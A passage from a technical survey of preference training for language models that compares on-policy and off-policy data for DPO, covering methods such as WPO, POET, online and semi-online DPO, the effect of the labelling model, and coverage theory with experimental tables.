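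The most informative experiment applied the weights to one member of the pair at a time. Weighting by the familiarity of the rejected response alone did about as well as full WPO. Weighting by that of the chosen response alone did worse than full WPO in every setting, and worse than plain DPO in most. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should be on-policy and that this matters less for the chosen one. The three-word example predicts the same, since training against words the model already rarely produces has little effect. This conclusion seems to conflict with the warning in *3D-Properties* about combining off-policy chosen responses with on-policy rejected ones. The source of the chosen responses may explain the difference. Official solutions to maths problems differ from a model's own answers in style as well as correctness, and a model may learn the style. The chosen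 responses in WPO's data came from chat models, which probably write more like each other.

### A reward that rises while the writing stays the same

DPO's implicit reward measures how much training has changed the probability of existing text. It can improve on every training pair without much change in what the model generates. Xiao and colleagues call this the reward-generation gap and attribute part of it to exposure bias. Their remedy, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter.

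POET includes a theorem to support shortening responses. If each shortened response gets credit for the rewards of its tokens so far plus the value of the best possible continuation, the ideal policy is the same as for full responses. Nobody can compute that value, so POET leaves it out, on the grounds that the difference between the two continuations becomes small after enough tokens. A reward model ranked the shortened responses in the same order as the full ones in 91.4% of off-policy UltraFeedback pairs and in 93.8% and 98.5% of two sets of on-policy pairs.

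Most of POET's gain over plain DPO seems to come from equal lengths rather than better openings. On the Mistral model, plain DPO scored 12.9% and POET 24.7%. SamPO, which evens out length by computing the reward on a random subset of tokens, with no preference for early ones, reached 22.4%. D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight and later ones progressively less, reached 15.1%.

The results differ for SimPO, a relative of DPO that already averages its reward over the length of the response. SamPO did not improve its score (20.0% to 19.6%), while POET raised it to 24.2%, so the openings of responses may matter for SimPO. The prefix account also fits the safety results, because a refusal usually begins in the first few words. POET raised the Mistral model's share of safe responses from 45.2% to 82.1%.

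POET lowered SimPO's win rate by 2.8 points on the on-policy Llama-3 pairs with 93.8% consistency. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the rankings that the cut reversed. Reversals can't be the whole explanation, because the UltraFeedback pairs had more of them and gave the largest gains. The average difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses was also only about a quarter as large in the set where POET failed as in the set with 98.5% consistency. Xiao and colleagues advise against using POET for mathematics, where the final answer comes last and the cut may remove it.

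## What did the studies that favour on-policy sampling find?

People who argue that on-policy data helps a model learn preferences usually cite two studies from 2024. Both found large gains, but both also gave the on-policy model new labels that the off-policy model didn't get. Two other studies from the same year removed most of this labelling advantage and still found a gain, although it depended on the task.

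### New pairs at every training step

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish two mismatches between a dataset and the policy trained on it. One exists from the start if another model wrote the responses, and the other grows as training changes the policy. Fine-tuning the reference model on the dataset first, as Rafailov and colleagues advise, reduces only the initial mismatch. Sampling new responses from the current policy at every step avoids both.

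Their policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, after supervised fine-tuning. At each step, the policy generated two responses to each prompt, and the much larger PaLM 2-L picked the better one. For comparison, they trained an identical copy with offline DPO on existing human-labelled pairs. The tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful or harmless answers in conversation. Human raters then compared the two models' responses and scored them from 1 to 5. The table also covers IPO and SLiC, two relatives of DPO with different loss functions.

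| Task and loss | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Quality, online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 / 3.57 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 / 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 / 3.23 |

Some of the samples were probably small. For example, the percentages for summaries with DPO are consistent with 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses. But margins this wide are very unlikely to be due to chance. The online DPO model also wrote longer responses, which raters tend to like, though its summaries scored higher than the offline model's even at the same length.

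On the summaries, offline DPO improved at first and then got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps, which Guo and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it at around 4,000 steps. At 128 pairs per step, the online model had by then trained on about half a million pairs, each with a new label, while the offline model was limited to a fixed set. The two models therefore differed in their supply of new labels as well as in whether their training text was on-policy.

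### DPO in rounds

Dong and colleagues refreshed their data much less often. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B themselves and then ran three rounds of DPO, each with 20,000 new prompts. The policy generated at least eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. They paired the best response with the worst, which makes the preference gap wider than pairing two random samples would.

The length-controlled win rate was 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after DPO in rounds. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user prompts, the scores were 5.6, 22.4 and 29.1. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed between the two kinds of DPO. Grade-school arithmetic rose from 79.8% to 80.7%, and a test of truthfulness fell from 61.8% to 60.4%. Dong and colleagues say that training in rounds mostly improved the style of the responses, which became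 more detailed and used more lists and bold type, so the preferences the model learned were partly about layout.

Their offline baseline differed from the three iterative rounds in more than who wrote the responses. It made one pass over Nectar, a public preference dataset, while each round made two passes over its data. The prompts and the source of the labels also differed. There is little doubt about the direction of the result, since *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* also reports that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO. But these differences make it harder to tell how much of the nine-point gain comes from who wrote the responses.

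### New responses or new labels?

Responses newly sampled from the policy don't come with preference labels, as those in a public dataset do, so the experimenter needs a judge to label them. This judge may be better than the one who labelled the dataset, or may agree more closely with the judge used in the final evaluation. An on-policy model can then win because of the new labels, even if the new responses are no more useful for training than the old ones.

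Guo and colleagues showed how much this can matter by replacing the labeller with smaller versions of PaLM 2 on the summarisation task and keeping everything else the same. With Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO's win rate against offline DPO changed as follows.

| Labeller | Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the policy) | 35.8% |

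All three online models learned from their own fresh responses, but two of them lost to a model that learned from old human-labelled pairs. In another run, replacing PaLM 2-L with a trained reward model as the labeller produced a policy that won less than 30% of comparisons with the original. Asking PaLM 2-L to prefer very short answers lowered the human quality score on the helpfulness task from 4.08 to 3.26, below offline DPO's 3.44.

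But labels don't explain the whole gain, because fresh responses can help even when the labeller is weaker than the policy. When Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on its own fresh responses to the helpfulness task, with labels from the weaker PaLM 2-XS, it beat offline DPO in 59.4% of comparisons. With labels from the stronger PaLM 2-L, it won 89.3%, so a better labeller helps a lot more.

Dong and colleagues ran a similar check with UltraRM-13B as the reward model. Three rounds of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of only 20.7%, slightly below the 22.5% of offline DPO. UltraRM favours long responses more strongly than their own reward model (the correlation between reward and length is 0.19, against 0.06). When they subtracted a length penalty from their own model's rewards, the win rate rose to 38.1%. With on-policy sampling throughout, changing only the reward therefore moved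 the win rate by 17 points, about twice the gain over offline DPO.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* describes a related problem in the fine-tuning stage that precedes preference training. Developers often use a weaker model to write the fine-tuning data than to judge the responses afterwards, and the paper attributes virtually all of the improvement from preference training to this practice. If that is right, some of the apparent benefit of preference training comes from switching to a stronger model.

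One way to control for new labels is to train the labeller only on the pairs that the offline model also gets. Both models then start from the same judgements about what people prefer, which makes a gain from online training more surprising. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) both use this design.

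### When fresh samples help

Online DPO trains on fresh samples from the model and pushes down the probability of rejected responses. Tajwar and colleagues varied these two features separately to find out when each is useful.

They built three tasks in which only the length of a response counts, so that they could measure success exactly:

- In Min Length, shorter is always better, but the reference model rarely writes very short responses.
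- In Mode Length, the best length is the average one, which the reference model produces all the time.
- In Skew Length, shorter is again better, and 95% of the responses in the dataset have been cut to random, mostly short lengths. The data therefore look quite different from what the reference model writes.

To vary how fresh the training responses were, the researchers had the policy generate between 64 and 256 responses at a time, then trained it on them in batches of 64. With 256 responses, the policy has been updated three times before it trains on the last batch. To test the effect of training against rejected responses, they compared offline DPO with plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

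| Task | Effect of fresher samples | Effect of pushing down rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Faster learning, better result | Clear gain |
| Mode Length | Little difference | Little difference |
| Skew Length | Faster learning, better result, with wider gaps | Clear gain |

Both ingredients help when the reference model seldom writes the best responses, but make little difference when those responses are already common. Their benefits also add up. DPO on fresh pairs, ranked by the learned reward model, gave the best results in Min Length and Skew Length, while all methods performed about equally in Mode Length.

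Tajwar and colleagues expect real preferences to resemble Min Length more than Mode Length, because labellers tend to favour responses much longer than those a reference model usually gives. They tested this on AlpacaFarm, a simulated preference benchmark, with Pythia-1.4B as the policy and a reward model in place of human labellers. Fresher samples again led to higher rewards. However, this test used two other training methods, a simple form of reinforcement learning and a weighted form of imitation, so it provides little direct evidence about DPO.

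Tajwar and colleagues also found that DPO can make chosen responses less likely. When they trained Pythia-1.4B on pairs written by the reference model, the probability of both responses fell. The chosen responses became more likely when they trained Mistral 7B on off-policy pairs from stronger models, such as a GPT-4 response against a GPT-3.5 one. They attribute the increase to the larger model and the greater difference between the two responses. The second part of this explanation fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the chosen response's probability falls most when the two responses are similar. Off-policy data may have the advantage in this respect.

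A simplified theory in the paper explains why learning from one's own samples can be fast, and it also implies a limit. Let $q(y)$ be the ideal policy's probability for response $y$ and $p_t(y)$ the current policy's. Imitating good responses from a fixed dataset reduces the KL divergence of $q$ from $p_t$ (the forward direction). Learning from one's own samples reduces the divergence of $p_t$ from $q$ (the reverse direction). If every response has its own logit, one step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of $y$ by

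$$\text{forward:}\quad \eta\,\big(q(y) - p_t(y)\big) + c$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad \eta\; p_t(y)\Big[\log\frac{q(y)}{p_t(y)} + D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q)\Big] + c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are the same for all responses. The reverse update can shift probability between common responses very quickly. But the factor $p_t(y)$ makes it tiny for a response that the policy hardly ever writes. Suppose the policy gives a good response a probability of 0.001 and an ordinary one 0.999, and the ideal policy would give each 0.5. One reverse step then changes the log-odds between the two about seventy times less than one forward step of the same size.

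This seems to conflict with the finding that fresh samples help most when good responses are rare. The likely explanation is that a policy can reach very short responses in stages. Some of its responses are always shorter than others, and each round of training makes slightly shorter ones more common. A dataset of responses from the reference model contains only the first stage. Where there are no useful stages, as with a fact the model doesn't know, a dataset that contains the right answer should do better.

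### The same loss, with and without fresh samples

Tang and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of online and offline training. Both sides start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same loss, IPO. With $\rho(y)$ again standing for the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, the usual form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

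DPO always rewards a wider gap between the two responses, whereas IPO sets a fixed target for the gap. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the standard setting in these experiments, the target is 5, so the ratio between the two probabilities should grow by a factor of about 150. Tang and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for DPO because earlier work found similar results with both losses.

The experiments used four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and comparisons from Chat Arena, a website where users vote on responses from two models. An 11-billion-parameter language model, trained on the original preferences, relabelled every pair in place of human judges. The offline policy, which had 770 million parameters, trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, a separate preference model of the same size trained on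 those pairs and then labelled the policy's new responses. Finally, the 11-billion-parameter model compared each policy's responses with those of a strong baseline on 2,048 prompts.

A policy that has moved further from its starting point has had more opportunity both to improve and to exploit errors in the labels. Tang and colleagues therefore compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. For both online and offline training, the win rate rose with distance and then fell. At a given distance the online policy was generally better, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two datasets. The comparison also gave offline training some advantage, because its results come from a search over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online results use one setting, which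 earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task.

Classic exposure bias is an unlikely cause of this gap. Responses were limited to 128 tokens in training, and He and colleagues found little harm at such lengths. Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned the starting model on both responses from every pair before preference training, so the offline data were close to on-policy at first. Most of the mismatch arose later, as the policy changed.

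### Replaying the online data out of order

A changing policy produces more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains, so the gap might come from better coverage. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset for a new copy of the starting model. With the pairs in their original order, the new copy should go through the same updates as the online policy, and it did, apart from small numerical differences. When they shuffled the pairs, the result was hardly better overall than ordinary offline training, although on Chat Arena it came much closer to the online result.

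This is the best evidence that freshness itself matters, because the online and shuffled runs used the same responses, labels and number of pairs. The comparison also rules out another form of the label problem. The separate preference model ranked new pairs more accurately than the offline policy could, so it may have learned more from the same human judgements. But the shuffled run used that model's labels too, and still did worse.

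Two further experiments limit the conclusion. In the first, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only raises the probability of the better response in each pair. Online training still beat training on the original dataset in most cases, but the shuffled data now did about as well as the online data. One reading is that training needs fresh samples when it pushes against rejected responses, which agrees with the three-word example and with the weighting experiment of Zhou and colleagues. A simpler reading is that policies trained with this loss changed less, so their data went out of date more slowly.

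The other experiment used larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters. As the policy grew, training on the shuffled data came closer to matching online training on two of the three tasks. The gap between online training and training on the original dataset also shrank, but much more slowly. So as models grow, having the right responses in the dataset may become more important relative to their order.

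### Strong responses and familiar ones

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training suffers because the responses in its dataset are mediocre. They used the final online policy, after 4,000 steps, to generate both responses to every prompt. The 11-billion-parameter model labelled these responses and later judged the results. The offline policy therefore had better responses and better labels than the online policy had trained on, but it improved only slightly on the starting model.

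The result is some evidence against Pan and colleagues' view that the quality of the chosen response matters most, but it doesn't refute that view. Two samples from one strong policy may be almost equally good, so comparing them may teach the model little. To check for this, Tang and colleagues built more datasets that varied both how much the responses differed and how close they were to the starting model.

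| Writers of the two responses | Close to the starting model? | Large difference? | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | No | Hard to beat |
| Starting model, and policy after 800 steps | At least one | Yes | About as good, depending on the task |
| Policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | Neither, or less so | Yes | Worse |
| Policy after 4,000 steps, twice | Neither | No | Worse, little above the starting model |

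Having at least one response from the starting model helped, but a larger difference between the responses did not help when both were unfamiliar. Since the policy after 800 steps is usually better, the starting model presumably wrote most of the rejected responses, which again suggests that familiarity matters most for rejected responses.

The new pairs improved offline learning relative to the unfamiliar datasets, but had no consistent advantage over the original dataset, which already resembled the starting model's output. Tang and colleagues summarise this as "making the dataset more on-policy improves offline learning", but it would be fairer to say that moving the data away from the starting model did harm, even when the responses got better.

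They also think existing theory does not predict the failure of the strong responses. The ideal policy under IPO maximises its win rate against the model that wrote the data, so they would expect it to improve on that model. They suspect the theory fails because it assumes that the data could contain any possible response. But the IPO objective also subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for ten units of KL divergence is as large as the whole range of win rates from 0 to 100%. If the strong policy had moved far enough from the starting model, even the ideal policy could be worse than the strong policy.

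Offline policies were better than online policies at telling good responses from bad ones, so poor discrimination does not explain their weaker performance. When responses were ranked by implicit reward, offline policies put 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs in the right order, while online policies managed slightly less than half. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to win rate. Chosen responses became less likely in every run, especially the offline ones, so the offline policies seem to have separated chosen from rejected responses mainly by making the rejected ones even less likely. This is the same pattern as Xiao and colleagues' reward-generation gap.

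No policy, including those trained online, could rank its own responses better than chance, so online training did not work by making the policy good at ranking. As soon as the policy learns to distinguish the responses in one batch, it starts generating different ones, and the next batch compares those. Over thousands of steps, this moves the policy towards better responses without teaching it to rank any particular set.

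### How recent must the samples be?

Sampling at every step takes a lot of compute and turns out to be unnecessary. In an appendix, Tang and colleagues shuffled the online data to different degrees. When they shuffled it slightly, so that each pair stayed near its original place, the offline policy did as well as the online one. It did worse only when they shuffled the data extensively.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at a more useful scale in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of responses written by a copy of the model, and replaced that copy with the current policy every $s$ updates. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the copy is never replaced. They call the settings in between semi-online. Even the offline responses are on-policy at first, because the starting model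 wrote them.

For mathematics, a program checked the final answer, and each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. For general instructions, a reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the best and worst responses. The labeller was the same for every value of $s$, so a better labeller could not explain any advantage of the online model. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

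| Copy replaced | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no DPO | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | not reported |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 updates | not reported | not reported | 78.7% |
| Every update (online) | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |

Offline DPO achieved about half the gain of online DPO. Semi-online DPO achieved the full gain on mathematics when it replaced the copy of the model that generates responses every 100 updates, and nearly the full gain on AlpacaEval 2 when it did so every 10. The differences between the online and semi-online runs on mathematics are within the margin of error. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that Lanchantin and colleagues ran strictly on-policy, scored 58.1%, 38.8% and 75.2%, no better than semi-online DPO.

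The mathematics results are particularly informative because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on anyone's taste or on which version of the model wrote it. But changing $s$ may have changed more than the age of the responses. In some runs, the reference model was updated together with the copy, which lets the policy move further from its starting point before the penalty becomes large. The instruction task used only 1,000 prompts over 1,500 steps, so an offline run may also have reused the same pairs while the online run trained on new ones. A comparison at equal KL divergence, like Tang and colleagues', would help to separate these effects.

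*BPO* (2024) penalises distance from the model that wrote the current samples, whereas online methods usually penalise distance from a fixed reference model, even after newer models have written the data. With only one additional phase of data collection, BPO raised the win rate from 72.0% to 80.2% on summaries and from 82.2% to 89.1% on helpfulness. Collecting new data once can therefore improve results considerably, at least if the reference model is updated too.

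Tajwar and colleagues seem to have found that samples become harmful much sooner. In Min Length, samples at most three updates old already slowed learning, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues saw no harm from samples up to 100 updates old. The comparison is loose, because Tajwar and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, in this test and measured speed as well as the final result. Counting updates is also a poor way to measure a sample's age. In Min Length the policy has to change its behaviour drastically, so a few updates can make its earlier responses unrepresentative. In Mode Length it hardly has to change, and old samples did little harm.

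Reusing samples was less of a problem than using older ones. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each set of samples as with one. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's correction, which ignores samples once the policy's probability for them has changed too much. But the same correction was presumably active when they tested older samples, so it can't fully explain why age was harmful and reuse was not. A method that imitated the best of several samples, without this correction, learned faster with two passes than with one but got worse with many.

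Being able to train on responses from a somewhat older copy of the policy is a considerable practical advantage for DPO. If that copy needs replacing only every 10 or 100 updates, many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues, instead of waiting for the updated policy after each step.

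## Does theory predict that on-policy data should help?

Theory predicts an advantage for on-policy data, mainly over older samples from the same model. The explanation is coverage, or how well the data represents the responses the ideal policy would give.

Suppose a policy writes a good response to a prompt once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 responses, so the good one appears about twice, which is little to learn from. If a first update raises its probability to one in 50, the next 1,000 pairs, sampled from the updated policy, contain it about 40 times. Sampling all 2,000 pairs from the original policy would have produced it only about four times.

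Theorists measure coverage by dividing a response's probability under the ideal policy by its probability under the policy that generated the data. If the ideal policy gives the good response a probability of one half, this ratio is 500 for the starting policy and 25 for the updated one. The largest such ratio over all responses is called the coverage constant, and learning takes more data when it is larger.

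Sampling from the current policy can both improve coverage and reduce exposure bias, but these are different explanations of why it helps. Exposure bias concerns the prefixes inside a response, so it can't arise when every answer is one word long, although coverage can still be poor if the right word is rare. A stronger model's answers may cover the best responses well and still consist of prefixes the policy would never write. Most theorems about coverage treat a whole response as a single choice and don't model prefixes, so they can't count as evidence for the exposure-bias account.

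### Why offline DPO needs broader coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare offline DPO with online RLHF. They assume that the reference model wrote the dataset, so the data are on-policy at the start. For DPO they require global coverage, which means that some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every response } y$$

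DPO has a guarantee only if the reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$, because a policy could put all its probability on any one response. DPO then falls short of the ideal policy by at most order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit rewards on the reference model's responses.

Their counterexample has three possible responses, but the reference model generates only two of them. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards that are 0.01 too low for both. With $\beta$ at 0.1, each of these two responses gets about 90% of its ideal probability, and the remaining 10% goes to the third. The reference model never generates the third response, so the KL penalty is infinite. Yet the difference between the two implicit rewards is correct, so the DPO loss is as low as it can be.

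Online RLHF measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so any probability that shifts to the third response raises the penalty. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$. Coverage then only has to hold for policies within that bound. Without the limit on scores, online training could fail in the same way, but developers usually clip or normalise rewards.

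Language models give every text some probability, so the strict failure never occurs, but the constants are enormous. The 200-token maths solution with a probability of $10^{-124}$ makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ at least $10^{124}$, so the guarantee for DPO is useless. For online training with scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy for the learned reward can make a response at most $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as likely as it is under the reference model, which is still a huge factor. These guarantees cover the worst case, and DPO often does far better than its guarantee.

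One reason is that responses share features. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses lie evenly along a line and the data compare only the first two. If the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, a model that assumes reward changes evenly along the line can infer that the third is best. (The paper prints the rewards in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst.) In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, DPO correctly raised the probability of a best response that was missing from the data. With 500 unrelated responses, it raised the average probability of the missing ones, good or bad. A dataset therefore needs to cover the relevant features, and it can do so without containing every good response.

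Their practical remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the offline pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled samples of the current policy.

| Test | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1.4B: win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 1.4B: KL from reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B: win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B: KL from reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
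| Llama-3-8B-Instruct: length-controlled win rate | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct: MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The Llama model started at 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.10 on MT-Bench, so HyPO avoided most of the damage that DPO did to its conversational ability. The fresh samples contain no information about preferences, so this gain comes from keeping the policy near the reference model. On-policy sampling helped, but the result doesn't show that a model learns preferences better from its own responses. HyPO also won fewer comparisons on summaries than PPO. Song and colleagues accept that their theory may not explain every advantage of online training.

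### How one round of sampling improves the next

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study how it changes when the policy keeps generating new responses and learning from the labels they receive. In their setting, a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(x,y)$ describes each response, and the policy has the form

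$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

The starting policy $\pi_0$ has $\theta = 0$ and also serves as the reference model. The ideal policy has another value, $\theta^*$, at most $R$ away from 0. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The aim is to estimate $\theta^*$ to within $\varepsilon$.

The coverage constant here measures how much more the features vary under the ideal policy than under the sampling policy, in the direction the sampling policy covers worst. Let $C(r)$ be its largest value for any sampling policy within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. $C(r)$ equals 1 at distance zero and never exceeds $e^{2r}$. If $C(r)$ equalled this bound, it would be about 1,000 at distance 3.45, 32 at half that distance and 6 at a quarter of it.

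Now take a learner that has only $n$ pairs from the starting policy, and write $C$ for $C(R)$. Leaving aside the number of features, its worst-case error is at least of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, whatever method it uses. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ it therefore needs

$$n_{\text{offline}} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Only roughly one pair in $C$ is informative about the rare responses that matter, and an accurate estimate takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ informative pairs. If we ignore constants, $C = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give a total of 100,000 pairs.

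On-policy DPO here means iterative DPO in which each round fits the policy only to its newest batch, while the original reference model stays in the loss. If $r_k$ is the distance from the target before round $k$ and $n$ the batch size, the distance afterwards is, up to constants,

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A first batch of about $C$ pairs is just enough to bring the policy closer. The closer policy has better coverage, so the next batch of the same size gives a more accurate estimate. The distance shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round, which means that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy:

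$$n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx C \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

With the same numbers, this is about 2,300 pairs instead of 100,000.

The full bound also contains a term for statistical noise, which remains even with perfect coverage. When this term is the larger one, on-policy DPO needs at least about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. With $R = 3.45$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the term is about 1,200 and makes no difference. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it rises to about 119,000, against 10 million for the offline learner. The advantage is then a fixed factor of $C/R^2$, here 84, and no longer grows as the required error shrinks. The paper's "exponential separation" applies only to the part of the number of pairs needed that comes from poor coverage.

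The offline bound also applies only to samples from the starting policy. For data from another model, that model's coverage constant replaces $C$. If a stronger model often writes the good responses and has a constant of 10, the same formula gives 1,000 pairs, fewer than on-policy training needs. So the theorem supports refreshing a model's own samples, but not preferring them to good responses from elsewhere.

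### Starting models that almost never succeed

On-policy training still has to sample a good response before it can make that response more common. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, an algorithm must draw roughly as many responses from the model as the coverage constant, up to a limit that grows exponentially with $1/\beta$.

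In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for online DPO with only two possible responses. For small $\beta$, they construct a starting model for which online DPO can fail in every round up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$, because the policy never samples the better response and labellers therefore never see it. With one pair per round and $\beta$ at 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. At 0.05 it is only six, so the result matters mainly when $\beta$ is small enough for the policy to move far from its reference model. Their remedy, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that makes the reference model's typical responses less likely, which encourages the policy to try others.

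In the example of the rare response, on-policy training could help a lot if the success rate is one in 1,000. If the rate is one in a billion, a batch of ordinary size will almost certainly contain no good response, but a dataset from a more capable model could supply one.

### Fresh samples in practice

Kim, Yun and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on summarisation with Pythia-1.4B, using a larger reward model to label the responses. The on-policy model trained for five rounds, generating two new responses to each prompt in every round. The comparison model made five passes over the first round's data, so both began with the policy's own responses. The on-policy model improved substantially over the five rounds, while the comparison model soon stopped improving and then got worse. But the on-policy model also received about five times as many distinct labelled pairs, which could explain part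 of the difference.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, again with a reward model as the labeller.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Grade-school arithmetic | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0% | 75.9% | 52.5% |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes | 41.3% | 76.5% | 57.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% | 76.8% | 53.6% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% | 77.4% | 54.9% |
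| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% | 77.3% | 55.5% |

On-policy DPO finished about four points ahead on AlpacaEval 2, but off-policy DPO scored higher on truthfulness. The on-policy gains shrank with each round (7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points). We would expect this if the policy were approaching its target, but almost any training method has diminishing returns. None of these scores measures coverage, so the experiments support the predicted advantage more than the proposed mechanism.

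### A sampler designed before training

Another result of Kim, Yun and colleagues weakens the case for purely on-policy data. They take half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution that they fix before training. With this mixture, DPO reaches the target accuracy in two rounds, with batches of order

$$n \approx \frac{d\,R^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The formula no longer contains the coverage constant, so a starting policy that produces the good response once in a million attempts needs no more data than one that produces it once in ten, provided that $d$ and $R$ are the same.

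The fixed half comes from an optimal experimental design, which chooses prompts and responses to minimise the greatest uncertainty about any response's score. After the first round, the estimate of $\theta^*$ is therefore not badly wrong in any direction, and the updated policy has good coverage. That policy's own samples in the second round then make the estimate accurate for the responses that the ideal policy would write.

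So the theory doesn't require every response to come from the policy, and varied data chosen in advance can provide much of the benefit of repeated sampling. But computing this design exactly is infeasible for a language model, because it requires a calculation over every possible response to every prompt. Kim, Yun and colleagues did not include it in their language-model experiments.

### Responses that never enter the data

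A simple inequality shows which pairs matter most. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, write $V$ for a policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, and $\delta(y,y')$ for the true difference in reward between two responses minus the difference in their implicit rewards. Then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi^*,\; y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\delta(y,y')\big]$$

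The current policy is close to ideal if its implicit rewards correctly compare its own responses with the ideal policy's. On-policy sampling supplies the current policy's responses from the start, but it supplies the ideal policy's responses only as training succeeds. This fits Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which familiarity mattered much more for the rejected response than for the chosen one.

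*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an argument for using responses from the current policy. Suppose the policy gives a bad response a probability of 0.9. If the dataset never contains that response, DPO never directly lowers its probability, and while that stays at 0.9, the best response's probability can't exceed 0.1. The more probable a response is under the policy, the more often it appears in on-policy data. Here, the bad response would appear in 99% of on-policy pairs, and in 18% of pairs the labeller would compare it with a different response.

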